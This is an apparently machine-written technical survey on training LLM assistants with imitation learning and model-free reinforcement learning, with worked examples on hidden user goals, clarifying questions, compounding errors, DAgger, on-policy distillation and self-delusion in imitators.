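# Imitation learning and model-free reinforcement learning for training helpful AI assistants

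## Helping a user whose goal the assistant cannot see

Imitation learning and model-free reinforcement learning are two ways of training an AI assistant. In imitation learning, the assistant learns to copy recorded examples of what experts did. In reinforcement learning, it tries things itself, receives a numerical score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat the kind that scored well. "Model-free" means that it learns without a model that predicts what will happen next, such as how the user will answer. Developers apply both methods to large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers who propose a new way to train assistants often compare it with one or both.

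While a chess program is given rules that define a win, an assistant's success depends on what the user wants, and users rarely spell all of that out. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj et al., 2026) points out that people usually begin with an incomplete request, and that no single message expresses everything they want.

### The interaction and the hidden goal

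The same paper describes a conversation in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. At each turn, the assistant's observation is the whole conversation up to and including the user's latest message, and its action is its reply. The user's reaction produces the next observation. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible reply to an observation; in an LLM assistant, the neural network is the policy. A reward is a number that grades what happened. It can come after every turn or only at the end, and the return is the sum of rewards over the whole interaction. In the experiments of Suh and colleagues, two LLM judges grade each finished conversation from 0 to 10, and the average of their grades is the assistant's only reward.

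The environment consists of everything, other than the policy, that determines the next observation. A robot arm's environment is mostly physics, while an assistant's is mostly the user. Given the conversation so far and the assistant's latest reply, the user determines how probable each continuation is. Developers can seldom train an assistant on enough conversations with real people, so they replace the user with a program called a user model, or a user simulator when it writes chat messages. Changing the simulator changes the environment, even if the assistant and the scoring stay the same.

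Each simulated conversation in this setup has a goal, such as getting a concise rewrite of a text. The simulator and the judges know the goal, but the assistant sees only the messages. Researchers often write this hidden goal as θ. If two users with different goals type the same words, the assistant has the same observation, so its policy must give both users the same reply, or the same probability of each reply, even when the right replies differ. The problem is called partially observable because θ is part of the state of the world and determines the reward, but the observations reveal it only in part. Each further message is evidence about θ, so a good policy uses the whole conversation, not just the last message.

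An assistant can be less helpful when it cannot see the user's goal. Suppose a user asks for a script that "removes duplicates" from a customer list. With probability 0.6 the user means exact duplicates, and with probability 0.4 near-duplicates, such as one customer entered twice with two spellings of the street. A correct script is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Asking a clarifying question subtracts 0.1 for the user's time and reveals which kind the user means.

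| Assistant's policy | User means exact duplicates (0.6) | User means near-duplicates (0.4) | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the script for exact duplicates | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Write the script for near-duplicates | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Ask, then write the right script | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Guessing the likelier meaning earns 0.6 on average, and asking earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Choosing randomly between the two guesses does not help, because any mixture earns between 0.4 and 0.6 on average. An assistant that could see θ would earn 1 every time, so hiding the goal lowers the best achievable average reward by 0.1.

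In general, asking beats guessing when 1 − *c* is greater than *p*, where *p* is the probability of the likelier meaning and *c* is the penalty for asking a question. With a penalty of 0.1, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 90% sure. Always asking is therefore also a mistake. If a user means exact duplicates 95% of the time, asking lowers the average reward by 0.05. A question brings −0.1 immediately and the reward of 1 a turn later, so scoring only the first reply would rank the guess (0.6) above the question (−0.1) and train the assistant to guess.

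### Four training signals and their overlap

Training methods for assistants fall into four families according to what the assistant learns from.

In imitation learning, the assistant learns from demonstrations, which are recorded requests, each paired with an expert's reply. Training raises the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's reply. For an LLM, this is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2026) relates SFT closely to behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. For the duplicates request, the demonstration might be a finished script or a question, and the assistant learns whichever one the expert wrote.

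In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own replies, and a test, a judge or some other scoring rule grades them. If the score is the return in the table above, a policy that sometimes asks and sometimes guesses will score higher when it asks. Two algorithms common in this literature, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), are model-free.

In preference-based training, a person, or a program standing in for one, compares two outputs and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most familiar version, developers fit a reward model to many such choices and then train the policy to score well on it. What the assistant learns about the duplicates request depends on whether the people comparing replies preferred the question to the confident script.

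In an assistance game, user and assistant both act, and they share one reward that depends on a goal only the user knows. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes one set in a Minecraft-like world. The goal is a house plan. The user starts building, and the assistant must infer from the user's actions what to build or dig next. During training, the researchers draw a house from a dataset and show it to the user model but not to the assistant. The duplicates table is a very small assistance game, because both parties want the right script but only one knows which it is.

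These families differ in their signals, but an algorithm can serve more than one of them. RLHF takes its signal from preferences and often uses PPO to improve the policy. In an assistance game, fixing the user's behavior turns the search for the best assistant into a partially observable problem with a single decision-maker, a result that Laidlaw and colleagues credit to earlier work by Shah and others. Any algorithm for such problems can then be used. Laidlaw and colleagues tried PPO, then wrote a model-based algorithm that predicts the user's actions and plans ahead. Suh and colleagues train the assistant with GRPO on scored attempts. The judges who score them know the user's goal but the assistant does not, so the setup is close to an assistance game, though it isn't called one.

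"Reinforcement learning did worse" can mean two different things. When PPO and a planning algorithm both play the same assistance game, the comparison is between algorithms, so a bad result for PPO is not evidence against the game as a training objective. When an assistant trained on demonstrations is compared with one trained in an assistance game, the objectives differ, and usually the algorithms do too. Papers in this area often report both kinds of comparison side by side.

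Most commercial assistants are trained with several of these methods in sequence, so they carry the effects of both imitation and reinforcement. Laidlaw and colleagues describe pretraining, followed by SFT and then RLHF, as the dominant way to train general assistants. Pretraining teaches the network to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. SFT then trains it to imitate example responses, and reinforcement learning adjusts its answers toward higher scores. Jiang and colleagues also describe SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and they report a growing number of hybrids that combine the two in a single stage.

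### When the request arrives in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi et al., 2025) reports the best-known test of how well such assistants cope with a user who has not said everything yet. The test splits each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into "shards", short messages that together carry the same information. One of the originals is a school arithmetic problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, and needs 60. In the sharded version, the user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready, then gives the rate, the target and the melting one message at a time.

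The six kinds of task were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables, and summarizing collections of documents. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. It was given all the shards and the conversation so far, and it selected which shard to reveal next, so a question from the assistant could bring out the relevant detail. Each of 15 models attempted every instruction ten times in each of three conditions: the original instruction in one message, all the shards as a bullet list in one message, and the shards spread over a conversation. This produced more than 200,000 conversations.

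Every model did worse when the information came in pieces. The proportional loss, averaged over the six tasks, was 39%. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test, fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 96.6 to 72.6 on code. In the bullet-list condition, the models kept 95.1% of their original score, so rewording the instructions can explain only a small part of the loss.

The drop came mostly from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues define aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores over repeated runs of one instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the instruction came through a conversation instead of a single message, aptitude fell by 16% on average while unreliability rose by 112%. Given the same instruction repeatedly in conversation, a model could do nearly as well on a good run as it did with a single message,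 but score about 50 points lower on a bad run.

The transcripts suggest that the loss occurred because models offered full solutions before they had the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built later answers on their own earlier mistakes. In the duplicates example, this would mean writing the script at once and continuing to patch it after the user had explained what was wrong. The two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Repeating all earlier shards at every turn recovered only 15 to 20% of the loss. In the ICLR conference version, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) add that warning the model that the conversation would probably be incomplete and spread over several turns gained about 1%.

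The test differs from the duplicates example in two ways. The missing facts arrive whether or not the assistant asks for them, so an assistant can get everything it needs by waiting. And a premature answer carries no direct penalty, because Laban and colleagues score each conversation by its best attempt. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model absorbs late information more than whether it can tell when a question is worth asking. Both features also make the test easier than real use, which is why Laban and colleagues think their figures understate the problem. But the users were simulated, and every task had an answer that a program could check or grade, so the figures cannot be used to estimate how often models fail in ordinary chats.

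The models in that study are now old, and newer ones do somewhat better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a loss of 33%, though some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) independently retested the effect on 627 instructions from the same benchmark and measured the absolute loss on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Luna lost .137, Grok 4.5 .164, GPT-4o .193, DeepSeek V3.2 .211 and Qwen3-14B .224.

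Those figures are not directly comparable with the original ones, because Li and colleagues scored only the final answer and turned the randomness setting down to zero. GPT-4o was in both studies, so it gives a rough conversion. The scores that Laban and colleagues published for it imply an absolute loss of about .28, compared with .193 in the retest. Within the retest, GPT-5.6 Luna loses roughly 30% less than GPT-4o, which is real progress but leaves most of the gap. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), looking up documents improved the answers, but with every retrieval method tested, the models still did worse on average when the question came in pieces.

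In the retest, Li and colleagues also directly tested the explanation about earlier mistakes. They took finished conversations, replaced all the assistant's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write its final answer again. On the tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures became successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Over all tasks, the average gain was only .027. A model's own earlier replies do mislead it, but they also help it fairly often, so they can account for only part of the loss.

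These results don't show which training method is responsible for the drop. The 15 original models differ in size and data, and most had been through pretraining, SFT and some form of reinforcement learning before testing. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, suspect the later stages because, they argue, standard training after pretraining rewards the immediate reply. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret it. Both groups agree that the models are able to solve the tasks.

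Either SFT or reinforcement learning can reduce the problem. In five open models of modest size, Chen and colleagues closed 75 to 100% of the gap on arithmetic problems by using SFT followed by a stage in which the model learns from its own single-message answers. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li et al., 2026) used reinforcement learning that rewards both correct answers and well-judged decisions not to answer yet, raising the multi-turn result from 62.6% to 75.1%. But fixing the problem with SFT does not show that missing or faulty SFT caused it, and the same is true of reinforcement learning. To find out what each method contributes, researchers have to start from one model, train copies of it in different ways, and test the copies on the same users.

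## How imitation learning trains an assistant

Behavior cloning turns a pretrained language model into an assistant by training it on conversations in which an expert played the assistant. The expert can be a stronger language model or a person hired to write good replies.

### From recorded conversations to a policy

Developers first collect the conversations, and software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A whole reply can count as one action, but training works on single tokens. At the token level, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the state as the prompt plus everything written so far, the action as the next token, and the trajectory, or record of one complete run, as the finished text.

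Next, developers mask the user's tokens. Every token gets a weight *m*, which is 1 if the expert wrote the token and 0 if the user did. The model still reads the user's messages, but only the expert's tokens count toward the loss, the number that training reduces. For one conversation the loss is

L = −Σₜ mₜ log π(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the token at position t, and π(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) is the probability that the policy gives it after everything that came before. Cui, Li and Li (2026), in *A Brief Overview*, write the SFT loss in the same way, as a sum over the response alone. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

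Take the user who wants a script that "removes duplicates" from a customer list. Suppose the expert's reply begins with "Do", as in "Do you want only exact copies removed?", while the model favors "Here", as in "Here is the script". If the model gives "Do" a probability of 0.2, the loss for that token is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. The network computes a raw score for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is simple: it is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the expert's. One training step of size 1, applied directly to the scores, has this effect:

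| Next token | Probability before | Change in raw score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do" (the expert's token) | 0.200 | +0.8 | 0.504 |
| "Here" | 0.700 | −0.7 | 0.394 |
| All others, treated as one | 0.100 | −0.1 | 0.102 |

The loss for this token falls to 0.69. Real training changes the network's weights rather than changing the scores directly, and it takes much smaller steps, each averaged over many tokens. Because the same weights produce every token in every conversation, training on one example also changes how the model responds to others, which can make those responses better or worse.

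Experts may answer the same request differently. If 70 of 100 experts wrote the script for exact duplicates immediately and 30 asked first, the loss is smallest when the policy guesses with probability 0.7 and asks with probability 0.3. With the rewards assumed earlier (0.6 on average for guessing, 0.9 for asking), the experts and a policy that copies them perfectly would both average 0.69. Always asking would average 0.9, but the loss doesn't measure which reply worked out better for the user.

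After training, the assistant generates a reply by sampling. A program draws one token from the policy's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply. From the second token on, the policy's input includes tokens it generated itself, whereas during training every reply token in its input came from the expert.

### Imitating the user and imitating an expert

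The loss mask determines whom the model imitates. In pretraining, every token counts toward the loss, so the model learns to continue any text as its author would. If developers mask the expert's tokens and count only the user's, the same loss trains a user simulator. Developers can use this simulator for autocomplete by showing its predictions to users as they type.

Autocomplete is imitation learning with the user as the demonstrator. Its data are cheap because everything a user types is a demonstration, so no one has to hire experts. But a perfect autocomplete would only type what the user was about to type anyway, which saves typing but reproduces the user's habitual mistakes. Halfway through the duplicates request, it might suggest "and sorts the list by name", but it would not point out that the list contains the same customer under two spellings unless users tend to point that out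 themselves.

SFT on expert replies can produce an assistant that is better than its user at the task, up to roughly the expert's level. However, someone has to write the replies and decide what each user wanted. The replies can also mislead the assistant if the demonstrator knows the user's goal but the assistant won't.

Both kinds are called "imitation learning" in comparisons, so readers can't conclude much from a result against an imitation baseline unless they know whose behavior the baseline copied. When masking the loss, developers also have to count the token that ends the expert's reply, because a model that never learns to produce it may go on to write the user's next message.

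### Why small errors can grow

The loss measures how well the model predicts the expert's next token given the expert's previous tokens. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) analyzed what can go wrong when the learner acts on its own. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, but in imitation learning, the learner's actions affect what it sees next. For example, in a racing game they used as a test, a learner that steers slightly wrong may end up at the edge of the track, where the training data has no examples because a good driver never went there.

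The same can happen to an assistant. Suppose it writes the wrong script where the expert would have asked a question, and the user complains that customers have disappeared from the list. Experts rarely cause such complaints, so few demonstrations show how to answer them well.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the resulting bound:

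J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of a task with T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. π is the learner and π* is the expert. The error rate ε is the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert encounters. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the expert in Ross and Bagnell's setting as deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same situation.

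The bound contains T² because it assumes the worst after a mistake. Until its first mistake, the learner is in situations the expert would also have reached, so the error rate ε applies. Afterwards it may be in any situation, and each remaining step may add the maximum loss of 1. An average error of ε per step adds up to at most Tε over the task's T steps, and each mistake can add at most T to the total loss. Multiplying the two gives T²ε.

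With an error rate of 1% and independent errors, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. How much the mistakes cost depends on whether the learner recovers:

| Steps | Chance of no mistake | Expected bad steps if it recovers at once | Expected bad steps if it never recovers | Bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 37 | 100 |
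| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 | 901 | 10,000 |

Going from 10 to 100 steps multiplies the damage by 10 for a learner that recovers immediately and by about 70 for one that never recovers. By 100 steps the bound is useless as a prediction, because the total damage over 100 steps cannot exceed 100. It is useful for showing how the damage can grow while Tε is still small.

The quadratic growth does occur in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example published by Kääriäinen in 2006, in which a learner has an error rate of ε as long as it receives the correct previous output. When it has to use its own previous output, the expected number of mistakes over T steps is

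T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2

The formula describes a chain of yes-or-no outputs in which a mistake persists until a second mistake cancels it. With an error rate of ε = 1% and T = 100 outputs, it gives about 29 wrong outputs, whereas the same learner would have made one mistake per 100 outputs in training.

The 37% figure depends on errors being independent. Suppose the learner handles 99 out of 100 conversations flawlessly and gets every step of the remaining one wrong. Its average error rate is still 1%, but the chance of a flawless conversation is 99%. The error rate per token or per turn therefore does not determine how often whole conversations fail.

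### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's own situations

If the trouble is that the data lack the situations a learner gets itself into, a natural remedy is to collect them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's algorithm, DAgger (dataset aggregation), does so in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each of these situations with the action they would have taken.
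4. Add the labels to all earlier data, train a new policy on the whole set, and return to step 2.

In early rounds, the developers can let the expert take some actions, so that the expert doesn't spend time labeling situations that only a bad first policy would reach. According to Ross and colleagues, the simplest version, in which the learner acts alone after the first round, often works best in practice. After the last round, the developers keep the policy that does best on validation data. In experiments by Ross and colleagues, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a simulated car and playing Super Mario Bros.

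For a policy with error rate ε in the situations it reaches itself, the guarantee becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always repair the damage within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is, and the cost grows in proportion to T. With u = 3 and an error rate of 1%, 100 steps add at most 3 to the expert's cost, where the earlier bound allowed 100.

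DAgger helps with recoverable errors by giving the learner examples of how to recover from them. But some mistakes cannot be repaired. If an assistant deletes the only copy of a customer list, no later reply will undo the damage, so u can be as large as T and the growth is quadratic again.

The error rate ε also covers different situations for the two methods. For behavior cloning, it covers the expert's situations, while for DAgger it is the error rate of a single policy across all the situations its successive versions have produced. Keeping the second rate low may be harder. Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger finds a policy nearly as good as the best one for that collected data if the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, whose graph is a bowl with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss, as a function of its weights, does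 not have this shape, so the theorem is a guide for LLMs but does not guarantee this result.

For a chat assistant, most of the work is in the third step. People would have to read conversations that went wrong because of the assistant's replies, write the next reply for each, and repeat this for the next version of the assistant. The second step also requires users, real or simulated, who respond to what the assistant actually said.

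### When behavior cloning is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic growth is not inherent in learning from fixed demonstrations. They analyzed behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss, the same loss that developers use for SFT. For a deterministic expert, and with J now standing for expected total reward, their bound is

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

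Here n is the number of demonstrated trajectories, R the largest possible total reward, |Π| the number of policies training chooses from, and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. The formula does not include the number of steps, so with a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the learner falls at most 0.014 short of the expert whether a task has 10 steps or 1,000. A neural network has far more than a million possible settings, so this example only illustrates how the formula behaves. Foster and colleagues extend the analysis to infinite policy classes.

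The proof counts the trajectories in which learner and expert disagree at least once, instead of the steps at which they disagree. The probability of such a trajectory is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control, because both pass through the same situations until they first disagree. Moving from the expert's situations to the learner's, which multiplied errors in the older analysis, therefore adds no error. A trajectory with a disagreement can lose at most R, however long it is. Minimizing the log loss amounts to fitting the probability of entire trajectories, which keeps the share with any disagreement low.

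The older bound is still correct. It fixes the error rate per step and lets the task get longer, so independent errors affect a growing share of trajectories. The newer bound fixes the number of demonstrations and the set of policies. Longer demonstrations contain more labeled steps, which can lower the error rate per step. If that rate does not fall, the mistakes must be concentrated in a few trajectories, like the one conversation out of 100 that went wrong throughout.

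Three conditions must hold for the imitator's shortfall relative to the expert not to grow with the length of the task. First, the set of policies must contain the expert, so that enough data could in principle lead to a perfect copy. Second, the total reward must stay bounded as the task gets longer. A single grade at the end of a conversation satisfies this, but if every step can earn a point, the maximum reward equals the number of steps and the shortfall grows linearly. Third, the policy must use the same parameters at every step, as LLMs do when one network writes every token. With separate parameters and a reward at each step, the shortfall grows quadratically.

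Human experts usually don't meet the remaining condition, determinism, because they may answer the same request in several good ways. Foster and colleagues prove a separate bound for such experts, in which the shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations. Halving the shortfall can therefore take four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many for a deterministic expert. The bound still does not depend on length if the only reward is one bounded grade at the end. If there is a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the length, even if the expert labels the situations the learner reaches.

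The first condition is the hardest to check for an assistant, and it may well fail, because a person writing replies can draw on knowledge and context that the model lacks. If the best available policy still errs at a rate ε on the expert's situations, cloning that counts mistakes can, in the worst case, again fall short of the expert's reward by an amount proportional to RTε. The log loss does better, but only if some available policy comes close to the expert's distribution over whole trajectories, which is a stricter requirement. Foster and colleagues mostly leave open what happens when the condition fails. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies this for methods in which the learner acts during training, with experiments on simulated control tasks.

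In their experiments, Foster and colleagues met the first condition by training a neural network as the expert and giving the imitator the same architecture. The imitator learned to make a stick figure walk and to play the Atari game BeamRider. As the length of each task rose from 50 to 500 steps, with rewards rescaled to keep the total constant, the imitator's performance stayed about the same, improving slightly in BeamRider.

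Foster and colleagues got a different result in their test closest to language. A small GPT-2 model had to complete strings of three kinds of brackets, closing every open bracket in the right order. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the model did worse as the strings got longer. Foster and colleagues suggest that longer strings require a more complex policy, and the expert network's weights did grow with length, which is consistent with this explanation. But longer conversations may well require a more complex policy from an assistant too, and if they do, the theorem does not rule out worse performance as conversations get longer.

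The results also weaken the general case for DAgger. With shared parameters and the expert inside the policy class, no method that queries the expert during training, as DAgger does, can beat log-loss cloning for every policy class. DAgger can still do much better than cloning on particular problems. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step example in which the expert's first action is random in a way that is very hard to learn, but the right response to any first action is easy to learn. Cloning has to learn the hard first step, while DAgger can get it wrong and learn to correct the mistake. They call the example somewhat contrived, but expect interaction with the expert to help in practice for reasons that depend on the problem.

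### On-policy distillation

A language model can label situations much more cheaply than a person can. In on-policy distillation, a smaller model, the student, writes an answer, and a stronger model, the teacher, computes how probable it would have found each token at that point. The score for a token is

log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

If the student wrote a token it had given probability 0.5 and the teacher gives that token 0.05, the score is ln(0.05/0.5) = −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the score is +0.47. The sum of these scores over an answer, averaged over the student's answers, equals the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from student to teacher, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence is zero only when the two models give every answer the same probability.

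Like DAgger, on-policy distillation gathers expert judgments on situations the learner itself reaches. It also resembles reinforcement learning, since the student learns from scores on its own attempts. However, it scores each token, while reinforcement learning often gives a single score to the whole answer. Zhao and colleagues classify training methods by who wrote the training text, so they count SFT on a teacher's answers as off-policy and group on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning.

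*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports results for a 4-billion-parameter student, Qwen3-4B, and a 30-billion-parameter teacher from the same family. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics competitions and two programming benchmarks.

| Test | Student before | After 10 training steps | At the end | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 21.4 | 42.4 | 48.0 | 62.8 |
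| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 10.0 | 23.5 | 27.1 | 44.2 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 75.3 | 76.2 | 77.2 | 86.6 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 64.5 | 66.7 | 69.1 | 75.1 |

On AIME, ten training steps produced about four fifths of the total gain. By the end of training, the student had closed 64% of its gap to the teacher on AIME, but only 17% on HumanEval+. Training steps are a rough measure of compute, because in each one the student writes complete answers and the teacher evaluates them. A full comparison of the two models also takes memory, because it covers every token in the vocabulary at every position. For a 10,000-token answer and a 150,000-token vocabulary, that means 1.5 billion probabilities per model. Scoring only the tokens the student wrote reduces this to 10,000.

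In the same work, most of the learning came from the beginning of each answer. In a test with a smaller student and teacher, training on the first 30% of each answer's tokens did about as well as training on all of them, while training on the last 30% helped little. As the student's text got longer, the teacher's chance of completing it correctly fell toward the student's own. A revised method that gives later tokens less weight scored 49.3% on AIME after ten steps, compared with 42.4% for the standard method, but its lead was only 1.7 points by the end.

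Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, call this problem reversed exposure bias. In language modeling, exposure bias usually means the mismatch that Ross and Bagnell analyzed, in which a model trained on another author's text must continue its own. In the reversed form, the teacher must continue the student's text, which is unfamiliar and possibly flawed. It then tends to give the student's tokens low scores without indicating anything better. In DAgger's guarantee, u is small only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes, which a teacher model often can't do.

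They address this by finding the point where the teacher starts to rate the student's reasoning as implausible, going back to the last sound step, and having the teacher continue from there. The training example keeps the student's mistake and adds the correction after it, so the student also learns how to recover. This improved results on reasoning tasks by about 3% on average.

Training can also become unstable. If the student writes a token to which the teacher gives almost no probability, the logarithm in the score becomes very negative, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the usual score only to tokens that the teacher could plausibly have produced. For other tokens, it trains the student toward the teacher's most likely alternatives. It also has the teacher write the opening of some answers. A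 student with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 41.3% on three mathematics tests before distillation, 46.8% after the standard method and 49.9% after this one.

Training on text written by the student may not be the only way to reduce exposure bias. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) used only text written by the teacher and combined two targets: the single token that the teacher chose, as in SFT, and the teacher's probabilities for all tokens. Students trained on both targets fit the teacher's text less well than students trained on the probabilities alone, but they turned out better because the gap between their performance on the teacher's text and on their own was smaller. The paper's explanation is that some tokens, such as a plus sign in a calculation, have to be exactly right, while others leave room for choice, and that imitating a single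 choice is safer when the token has to be exactly right. Across seven pairs of models, the methods that combined both targets outperformed the on-policy alternatives tested, at a reported training cost 9.7 times lower.

The experiments in these papers mostly use mathematics and programming problems, where the prompt states the whole task and no user replies. To train on conversations, developers would also need a user or a user simulator, because a teacher can score the student's tokens but cannot supply the user's reactions.

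In a variant called on-policy self-distillation, the same model acts as both teacher and student, but sees the correct solution only as the teacher. Cui and colleagues cite another group's finding that this extra information led the model to express less uncertainty, which improved its results on problems like those in training but worsened them on unfamiliar ones.

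## Where imitation fails in conversation with a user

An assistant can copy its demonstrations perfectly and still serve a user badly when the demonstrators knew something about the user that the assistant cannot see.

### Demonstrators who know the goal

If developers tell every demonstrator in advance what each user means by a script that "removes duplicates", the demonstrators have no reason to ask. They always write the script the user wants, which removes exact duplicates for 60% of users and near-duplicates for the other 40%.

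The training data contain the request and the reply, but not what the developers told the demonstrator, so the same message appears with two different replies. If 60% of those replies are the first script and 40% are the second, a perfect imitator writes them in the same proportions, regardless of which one the user wants.

| Policy | User means exact duplicates (0.6) | User means near-duplicates (0.4) | Average return |
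|---|---|---|---|
| Informed demonstrator | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Perfect imitator | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Always write the script for exact duplicates | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Ask, then write the right script | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The imitator is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), which is worse than always guessing the more likely meaning. More demonstrations or a larger network would not help, because the loss is already as low as it can go. Developers could raise the average to 60% by making the assistant always send its most probable reply, but it would still never ask what the user meant, because no demonstrator did.

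The theorem by Foster and colleagues does not rule out this failure, because these experts' replies depend on θ and no policy that reads only the messages can match them.

Informed demonstrators are easy to create by accident. A person who makes up a request and then writes the ideal reply knows what the request means. The same problem arises when a language model writes both sides of a practice conversation.

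### When the imitator's own guess counts as evidence

A second problem appears once the conversation continues. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. But in every recording, the box the expert opened contained the prize, so after its random pick the model predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half.

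Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. In the recordings, the expert's choice is good evidence of where the prize is, because the expert knew. The model's own choice isn't evidence, but it looks the same in the text.

In the duplicates example, suppose the imitator happens to write the script for near-duplicates. In its training data, that script only ever went to users who meant near-duplicates. Its later replies will therefore be the ones that suit such a user, as if the probability of that goal were 1. The right probability is still 0.4, because the user hasn't said anything new. (The network need not store such a probability anywhere. It is a way of describing which replies the network goes on to produce.)

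If the demonstrators were perfectly reliable, no later message could lower the probability below 1. To see the effect of feedback, suppose instead that they write the wrong script 10% of the time, and that 20% of users who receive the right script reply "the result looks off", compared with 70% of users who receive the wrong one. The imitator writes the script for near-duplicates, and the user sends that reply.

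| Probability that the user means near-duplicates | If the script counts as a demonstrator's choice | If the script counts as the assistant's own guess |
|---|---|---|
| After the script | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| After the complaint | 0.63 | 0.16 |

The complaint should make the assistant switch to the other script. The imitator instead still favors the one it wrote. The two columns come from two versions of Bayes' rule, where *a* is the assistant's action and *o* is what the user replied:

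P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a), from the theory of causal inference, means that someone set the action a without knowing θ. The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), the probability that a demonstrator with goal θ would take action a. This factor is 0.9 for near-duplicates and 0.1 for exact duplicates, so the imitator's random draw raises the probability of near-duplicates from 0.40 to 0.86.

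Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambler with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert, who knows which is best, plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Two imitators each played three runs of 20 rounds. The imitator that counted its own past choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two runs. In one of them it played the same bad machine in 19 of the 20 rounds, although it won only five times. The imitator that used the second formula played the best machine almost exclusively in the last five rounds of every run. Three runs illustrate the effect but are too few to estimate how common it is.

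Self-delusion does less harm in a chat when users write clearly. If the user replies "you merged two different customers called Anna Smith", the message makes the mistake clear under either formula. Ortega and colleagues expect trouble mainly when messages are ambiguous and the assistant cannot gather more information. Laban and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their transcripts, where models kept building on their own mistaken answers, but the test Laban and colleagues used cannot distinguish self-delusion from other causes.

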